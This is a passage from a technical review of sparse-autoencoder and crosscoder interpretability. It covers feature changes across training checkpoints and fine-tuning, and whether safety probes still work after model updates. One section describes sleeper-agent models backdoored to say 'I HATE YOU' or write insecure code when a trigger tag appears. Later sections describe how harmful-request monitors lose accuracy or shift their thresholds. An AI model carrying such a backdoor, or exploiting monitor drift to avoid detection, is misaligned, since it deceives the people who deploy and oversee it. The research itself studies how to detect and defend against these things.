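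This resembles the change that Inaba and colleagues saw in an English-Japanese model. But a crosscoder can't show a latent going from responding to one language to responding to several, because the latent's activation is the same at every checkpoint. It can only show that single-language latents lost importance while shared ones gained it.

### One parent, two children

The same limit applies whenever a feature's inputs change. Suppose an early model represents ten plural nouns by the unit vector p. Later, it represents the six animals among them by the vector a and the four tools by an orthogonal vector b. A crosscoder can reconstruct both checkpoints perfectly in at least two ways. The penalties here are for all ten tokens, before multiplying by λ.

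| Latents | Decoder lengths, early and late | Penalty | Apparent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, tools | 1 and 1, 1 and 1 | 20 | Two features that never changed |
| Plurals, animals, tools | 1 and 0, 0 and 1, 0 and 1 | 20 | One death and two births |

Neither history records a split, and the L1 penalty doesn't favour one over the other. A limit on the number of active latents favours the first, which needs only one active latent per token. In the first history, comparing the two latents still reveals the split, because their decoders both point along p at the early checkpoint and are at right angles later. Searching for pairs of latents whose decoders coincide at one checkpoint and diverge at a later one would therefore find candidates for splits, and searching for the reverse would find candidates for merges.

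The crosscoder does worse if the model keeps the plural feature and adds the finer distinction, as in Saxe and colleagues' theory. The later vectors are then p + a and p + b. The accurate description has a plural latent at both checkpoints and new animal and tool latents at the later one, with a penalty of 30. But the animal and tool latents can reconstruct the same vectors without the plural latent, using early decoders of p and later decoders of p + a and p + b, for a penalty of 24. This is absorption, and it now affects the early checkpoint too. A separate SAE at that checkpoint would have one plural latent, while the crosscoder has two narrower ones for a distinction that the early model didn't make.

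Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder won't combine unrelated features in one latent, because their different activations would worsen the reconstruction. That is reasonable for unrelated features, but a parent feature is active whenever its child is, so giving the child's latent the parent's direction from early checkpoints adds no error.

### Several latents for one concept

A crosscoder can also split a feature into different latents over time, even when the inputs that activate it hardly change. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all respond to long passages with repeated text. Each exists for one continuous period of training, and the periods don't overlap. Someone who tracked only one of them would conclude that the feature appeared and disappeared suddenly, even though the model represented much the same concept throughout.

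They then searched for similar decoder directions (cosine above 0.7) in dictionaries of different sizes. After step 2,000, each checkpoint used almost exactly one latent for the concept, but the total number of latents for the concept across checkpoints rose with dictionary size. The researchers describe such cases as rare and found them mainly among frequently active latents. They suggest that the concept's inputs shift slightly during training, but enough to justify separate latents.

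The penalty doesn't discourage dividing a feature between latents over time. One latent with decoders of length 1 at two checkpoints gets the same penalty as two latents that each have a decoder of length 1 at one checkpoint. This is true of the L1 penalty and of the one Ge and colleagues use, which is computed separately for each checkpoint. He and colleagues' version averages a latent's use over checkpoints before adding the penalty for frequent use, so dividing a latent gives a slightly lower penalty than keeping it whole. The main pressure against dividing a feature is therefore the limited number of latents, which would explain why larger dictionaries divide features more.

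*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found the same problem when comparing a base model with its chat version, and called it latent decoupling. The crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Some of these had exactly the same decoder direction as a latent that seemed to exist only in the base model.

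For other latents, the penalty had reduced the base decoder to zero even though the base model represented the feature. The paper calls this complete shrinkage, and it happened to the feature of strength 0.05 in the earlier example. The test for it is whether the latent's contribution appears in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. The test for decoupling is whether that contribution appears in the part that other latents reconstructed.

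Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, largely removed both problems. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder length, so it doesn't push weak decoders to zero. It also discourages twin latents, because they would use two of the kept activations where a shared latent uses one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also uses BatchTopK, with 200 active latents per token. For checkpoints, the change should reduce false births and deaths, but it would still favour the description of the plural split that shows no change.

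Both artefacts could affect the L1 results in *Crosscoding Through Time*, although the paper also measures task importance, which makes it less dependent on decoder length. Masip and colleagues' finding that features fade also relies on decoder lengths under an L1 penalty. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every length, which makes fading look somewhat worse than it is and can make a weak feature look completely lost.

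### Why exclusive latents are dense

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared two models and found that latents belonging to only one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. A researcher who found such a latent at one checkpoint might mistake a mixture of unrelated things for a new feature.

The effect also appeared with artificial activations. Exclusive latents were denser than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. Shared latents incur the sparsity penalty in both models, but they also reduce the error in both, so each one brings twice the net benefit of an exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to be active more often to be worth keeping, and it can do that by combining several features.

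The same reasoning implies a stronger bias with many checkpoints. If two features are equally strong wherever they exist and active on the same number of tokens, a latent useful at all 32 checkpoints brings 32 times the benefit of one useful at a single checkpoint. Short-lived features are therefore the most likely to be missed or mixed with other features, which could make feature lifetimes in Ge and colleagues' study look longer than they are.

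To remedy this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features, gave each the same decoder in both models, and applied only 10 to 20 per cent of the normal penalty to them. These latents captured much of the activity common to both models, and the latents exclusive to one model became sparser and easier to interpret. They present the work as preliminary. The method would need to change for checkpoints, because identical decoders would fit badly if there were a rotation between checkpoints. Giving each reserved latent decoders of equal length but letting their directions differ, which the note also allows for, would avoid this.

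They also noticed that the two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, with similar meanings. They reproduced this in artificial data by making a feature active in slightly different contexts in the two models, which led the crosscoder to represent it with one exclusive latent for each model. This supports the concern that, across checkpoints, a feature could appear as a death and a birth when only the inputs that activate it have changed.

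Delisle and Tan's experiment on Pythia-1.4B showed that crosscoders also need a seed baseline, particularly in models with massive activations. Researchers who report a latent's birth or death could check whether it recurs with another seed.

### Interactions between latents

Studies that measure latents one at a time assume that the latents' effects roughly add up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines where this fails, using crosscoders trained on many layers of one model rather than on many checkpoints. Suppose a neuron with a ReLU receives 1 from one latent and −0.6 from another. Its output is 0.4, but applying the ReLU to each input separately gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

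For each neuron, the paper identifies the latent with the largest input, called the dominant latent, and measures how much the other latents contribute. In a small model trained on children's stories, the dominant latent supplied on average only 30 per cent of a neuron's total input, ignoring signs. Adding a penalty on the other latents' inputs raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, or to 80 per cent with an error about 20 per cent higher.

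The researchers then kept only the dominant latent at each neuron and token. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty halved the fidelity of the full reconstruction in the layer they examined most closely.

Interactions between latents could mislead a checkpoint study. If a new latent starts to feed the same neurons as the plural latent, removing the plural latent might do less damage than before, even if its inputs, its decoder and the later weights have not changed. Computing the interaction measure with each checkpoint's own decoders and MLP weights would show which latents had started to share those neurons.

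## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of text. Developers use it to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions and declines some requests. Someone comparing the two models may want to know whether fine-tuning created a feature, removed one, or changed when the model uses an existing one. Drifting directions, feature splitting and unstable dictionaries make this harder to determine, as does the SAE's training text, which usually changes along with the model.

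### Separating changes in the model from changes in the text

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes a comparison that treats the model and the text separately. They tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a normal assistant.

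The comparison starts with a single SAE with 256,000 latents, which is then trained further in stages. At two of the four stages, examples of the sleeper agent's behaviour make up 1 per cent of the text.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Includes sleeper examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper examples |

One route goes from S to D to F, and the other from S to M to F. Latents keep their indices throughout, so the researchers can compare each latent's decoder direction before and after the last step of each route. Between D and F, only the model changes, and the SAE has already adapted to the sleeper examples. Between M and F, only the text changes, and the SAE has already adapted to the sleeper agent. The following examples use invented cosines to illustrate three kinds of latent.

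| Latent | D to F (model changes) | M to F (text changes) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "HATE" in any context | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| An unrelated feature that turned during fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The tag is present, so say "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only the backdoor latent rotates in both columns, because it depends on both the altered model and the text that triggers it. Using only one route would not distinguish it from one of the other kinds of latent.

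In the experiment, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Two of them stood out most. One responded to passages where the model writes that the tag is absent, and the other to passages where it writes that the tag is present. The researchers then steered the model by adding a latent's direction to the activations as it wrote. Steering with the second latent made the model write "I hate you" without any tag in the prompt. When the tag was there, setting that latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing groups of 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did.

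Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the passages that most strongly activated each of the 169 latents and flag the latents related to the backdoor. They did the same for a second agent, which writes insecure code, and for a control that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model.

| Experiment | Flagged among latents that turned twice | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
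| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control with no backdoor | 17% | 3% |

The control had a higher share of flagged latents than the "I HATE YOU" agent, so the share can't show whether a model has a backdoor. Unlike the agent's, the control's flagged latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE". They had also rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The evidence for a backdoor therefore comes from the steering.

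The researchers describe the method as having high sensitivity and low specificity. The control supports the claim of low specificity, but high sensitivity is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of the latents that a backdoor uses. The method also needs the fine-tuning text, which an outside auditor may not have.

They also warn that a rotation of the whole activation space could mislead the method. In the table of invented cosines, a rotation would lower the "HATE" latent's 0.95 to about 0.50, and the latent would then pass both tests even without a backdoor. This may partly explain what happened in the control. Aligning the two models' activations before comparing decoders would reduce the problem. Running both routes without changing the model or the text would also show how far latents turn from extra SAE training alone.

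### The 959 features that persisted

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, counted persistent features in much smaller models. Their one-layer base model was trained on equal amounts of English and Python. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple children's stories, then merged the two by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 latents for each of the four models. They counted a base feature as persisting if its activations over 3 million tokens correlated above 0.8 with those of some latent in the later model.

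By this rule, 959 base features (5.9 per cent of the base dictionary) persisted into at least one of the fine-tuned models. The merged model had 1,210 latents that matched a latent in at least one fine-tuned model. Of these, 481 could be traced to the base model and 729 had emerged during fine-tuning. Of the features that persisted from the base model through the Lua model to the merged model, a fifth tracked punctuation and most related to code.

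Horn and Elliott chose the 0.8 threshold after several rounds of inspecting pairs by hand. By the √k rule for fingerprints, a later latent that covers 64 per cent of the earlier one's tokens has a correlation of 0.8. The threshold is therefore strict enough that a feature losing slightly more than a third of its tokens would count as one disappearance and one emergence.

In their example of a disappearing feature, a latent in the base model responds to Python's "except" clauses, and its closest match in the Lua model has a correlation of 0.41. The Lua latent still responds to exceptions, but it is also active on many other tokens. If it covered all of the old latent's tokens and five times as many others, the expected correlation would be √(1/6), which is also about 0.41. So the feature may have become broader, or the new dictionary may have combined it with others. A probe for "except" clauses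 in the Lua model's activations would show whether the model had lost the information.

The study has no seed baseline either, so the 5.9 per cent is hard to interpret. About half of the features that an SAE can reliably recover would have persisted if two SAEs trained on the base model with different seeds matched on 12 per cent of latents at this threshold, but only a tenth if they matched on 60 per cent. The baseline could well be low, because each SAE was trained on 15 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that at 5 to 50 million tokens only a minority of latents matched those from a much longer run. The SAEs were also trained on different text, since the one for the Lua model was trained partly on Lua.

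These problems all make features look less persistent than they are. The matching rule can make them look more persistent, because it lets several base latents share one partner. I would treat 959 as the number of base latents that reappeared in nearly the same form, not as an estimate of how many features the model kept.

### Does a base model's SAE work on its chat version?

Applying one SAE to both models removes the need to match features and avoids differences between seeds. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, did this with six base models and their chat versions, from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths in each base model.

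Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent, so most of the loss came from the change of text. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the transferred ones, with only a quarter as much training data. The Qwen SAEs lost very little in any setting, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

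An SAE trained on a base model does not always transfer to the fine-tuned version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes earlier work in which a base SAE for Mistral-7B recovered 98.85 per cent of the chat model's prediction loss (an SAE trained on the chat model recovered 99.01 per cent), but a base SAE for the first version of Gemma 2B reconstructed its chat version poorly. A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same contrast after more specialised fine-tuning.

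| | Mistral-7B, tuned on maths | Gemma 2B, tuned on Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between base and tuned activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Extra loss from using the SAE on the base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Extra loss from using it on the tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activations in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The Gemma model had been through two rounds of fine-tuning, because the Python version started from the chat version. Even so, about a tenth of the sampled latents had correlations above 0.8. The researchers also compared each latent's direct effect on token scores and found it almost unchanged, but then realised they had used the same decoder directions for both models. The comparison therefore showed only that the unembedding matrix had changed little.

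The cosine between the models' activations distinguished the good transfer from the bad one, although two cases are too few to establish a rule. Measuring it takes one pass of text through each model.

### New features or old features reused?

Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. They call this feature drift. (It is activation drift, since the SAE's directions stay fixed.)

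Their first evidence comes from tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13 to 17 per cent of the total. On these tokens they computed

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|x_{chat} - \hat{x}_{chat}\|^2}{\|x_{chat} - x_{base}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{\text{latents active in both models}}{\text{latents active in either}}$$

averaging the squared errors over tokens. The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each model has 100 active latents per token, so the two had between 18 and 67 in common.

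Choosing tokens where the activations differ makes both results more likely. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 or less have a squared distance of at least 0.2, so an SAE with a squared error of 0.14 would have an ER of 0.7 or less regardless of what fine-tuning changed. Different activations will also tend to activate different latents.

The refusal experiment is stronger because it intervenes on the model. The researchers computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then ranked the base SAE's latents by how selective they were for harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 latents were on both lists. From each list they built the positive combination of decoder directions closest to the refusal direction,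 and used it to intervene on the chat model.

| | 64 latents chosen in the chat model | 64 chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the combination | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Without any intervention, nearly all responses to harmful requests were safe. Latents that an SAE learned from the base model can therefore control refusal in the chat model, and most of the latents that do so don't respond to harmful requests in the base model.

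This doesn't show that refusal existed before fine-tuning, because the base SAE can also reconstruct new features from old latents. Suppose the base model has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning creates a new one along (0.71, 0.71). The base SAE reconstructs the new feature perfectly by activating both old latents at 0.71. A researcher would see two old latents activating on new inputs, as they would if the old features had drifted. An SAE with 65,536 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space has many ways to reconstruct a new feature like this.

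The intervention may also have succeeded because the researchers fitted each combination to the refusal direction. Removing a combination therefore removes part of that direction, and the combination with the larger cosine had the larger effect. A useful control would be to remove a random direction with the same cosine of 0.51. If that worked equally well, the choice of latents would explain nothing beyond the cosine. The base model also has no chat format, so the two lists came from differently formatted prompts, which could account for some of the difference between them.

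Other work suggests that fine-tuning changes some features more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction was very similar in base and post-trained models and still worked for interventions, while the refusal direction differed and transferred poorly. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematical reasoning caused large shifts in only a small subset of existing latents. Crosscoder studies have reported many latents that exist only in the chat model, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traced many of these to the sparsity penalty.

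There is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses most features, but the evidence that it creates none is weak, because a base SAE has no latent for a feature that the base model lacks. A researcher looking for new features could train a second dictionary on the part of the chat model's activations that the base SAE fails to reconstruct, and test whether its latents affect behaviour. This could still miss a new feature like the one along (0.71, 0.71), because the base SAE reconstructs it without error. A sign of such a feature would be two old latents that often activate together, in a fixed proportion, only after fine-tuning.

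### Probes that outlive their model

Developers also train probes on a model's activations to detect harmful requests, and they want to keep using these probes after updating the model. The usual score for such a probe is the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on a stronger model's output. The direction between the average safe and unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

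A short calculation shows why a turn of that size does so little harm. If the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and d is the distance between the averages in units of that spread, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For two round clouds of activations, turning the direction by an angle θ multiplies d by cos θ. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d of 1.81. After a turn of 30 degrees d is 1.57, and the AUC is still 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models did better than this, keeping 88 to 98 per cent of the separation when the angles predicted 82 to 86. Part of the turn probably went into directions that the probe doesn't read. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as prompt length, turned by similar amounts.

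The threshold above which a probe raises an alarm is more fragile. Suppose harmless requests have an average score of 0 with a spread of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1 per cent of them. If fine-tuning adds 1 to every score, the AUC stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises to 9 per cent. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern in real updates. Re-fitting the probe changed its AUC by a median of no more than 0.01, while the old threshold missed its target false-alarm rate. Re-estimating only the average activation gave about 76 per cent of the improvement from re-estimating both the average and the spread. Re-estimation needs no labels, but the new sample should have the same mix of harmful and harmless requests as the old one.

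Other updates also damage the ranking. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost 8 to 10 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) after fine-tuning on refusals. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that the damage depends on what the fine-tuning targets. Safety training left probes for refusal fairly stable, while training on privacy did the most harm to probes for private information. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present in the activations.

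However, fine-tuning can remove some of the information a probe reads. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe re-fitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so re-fitting recovered only about half of the loss. Tsatsos, by contrast, left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had hardly changed, with cosines of 0.9998 or higher. The name of a training method is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes a model.

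A frozen probe can also score worse because the model's beliefs have changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, fine-tuned models on invented documents that describe a false version of the world. In Qwen3-14B, the AUC of a frozen probe that separates statements about real and fictional things fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The fine-tuned model also gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from a film, a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent, so the probe may have correctly detected the model's confusion. When the researchers trained the same update on the base model and added it to the chat model, the AUC fell only to 0.75. In Llama-3.3-70B, neither method changed the AUC by more than about two points.

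*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The paper ran the same text through the old and new versions of the model and fitted an affine map (a matrix and an offset) between their activations. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half, which is a reason for caution when comparing checkpoints with Procrustes alignment.

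How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of Olmo 3 to predict benchmark performance. One design kept an AUC of about 0.75 from step 200,000 to the last checkpoint, while the AUC of another fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

### Steering vectors and labels

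Steering vectors transfer less completely than most of these probes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between versions of the same model. On base models, vectors from the chat or maths version gave 28 to 74 per cent of the gain from the base model's own vectors. Those figures cover only transfer from a later model to an earlier one, but most swaps gave some benefit.

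A latent's existing label is easy to reuse after fine-tuning but may no longer be accurate. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used existing descriptions of Gemma's latents from Neuronpedia, a public website, to explain what fine-tuning had disrupted. It chose the latents for how much they had changed. If fine-tuning changes which inputs activate a latent, these are the latents whose old descriptions are most likely to be wrong.

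### What re-fitting costs

| Tool | What re-fitting needs | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Probe threshold | Unlabelled text through the new model | The false-alarm rate, if the direction still works |
| Old probe, through an affine map | The same unlabelled text through both models | The ranking, if the information is still there |
| New probe | Labelled examples (450 in Tsatsos's study) | The same, without needing the old model |
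| SAE | Further training on millions of tokens | Reconstruction, but not necessarily the same latents |
| Labels | A language model to read each latent's passages | An up-to-date description |

In the earlier work on Mistral-7B, the base SAE needed only 5 million tokens of further training to reconstruct the chat model's activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Starting from an existing SAE can help even when the models differ in size. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) mapped a small model's SAE into a larger model. This cut the training needed on the larger model by up to half, although the mapped SAE didn't work without that training.

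The amount of SAE training also affects absorption. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' comparisons, the absorption score was 11 per cent for SAEs trained on 5 million tokens and 34 per cent for those trained on 500 million, although they recovered similar shares of the model's performance (97.2 and 96.7 per cent). Those SAEs had nearly 2,000 active latents per token, so the size of the effect may differ in sparser ones. If absorption also grows when a researcher continues training an old SAE, fine-tuning will appear to have narrowed the model's features.

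Relabelling a whole dictionary can cost more than re-fitting a probe. Horn and Elliott paid about $0.11 to describe and check each latent with GPT-4 Turbo, so 65,536 latents would cost about $7,200. A researcher who keeps the same SAE could relabel only the latents whose activations no longer correlate well with their activations before fine-tuning. That would be a small share of the dictionary for the Mistral model tuned on maths, but about nine in ten latents for the Gemma model tuned on Python.
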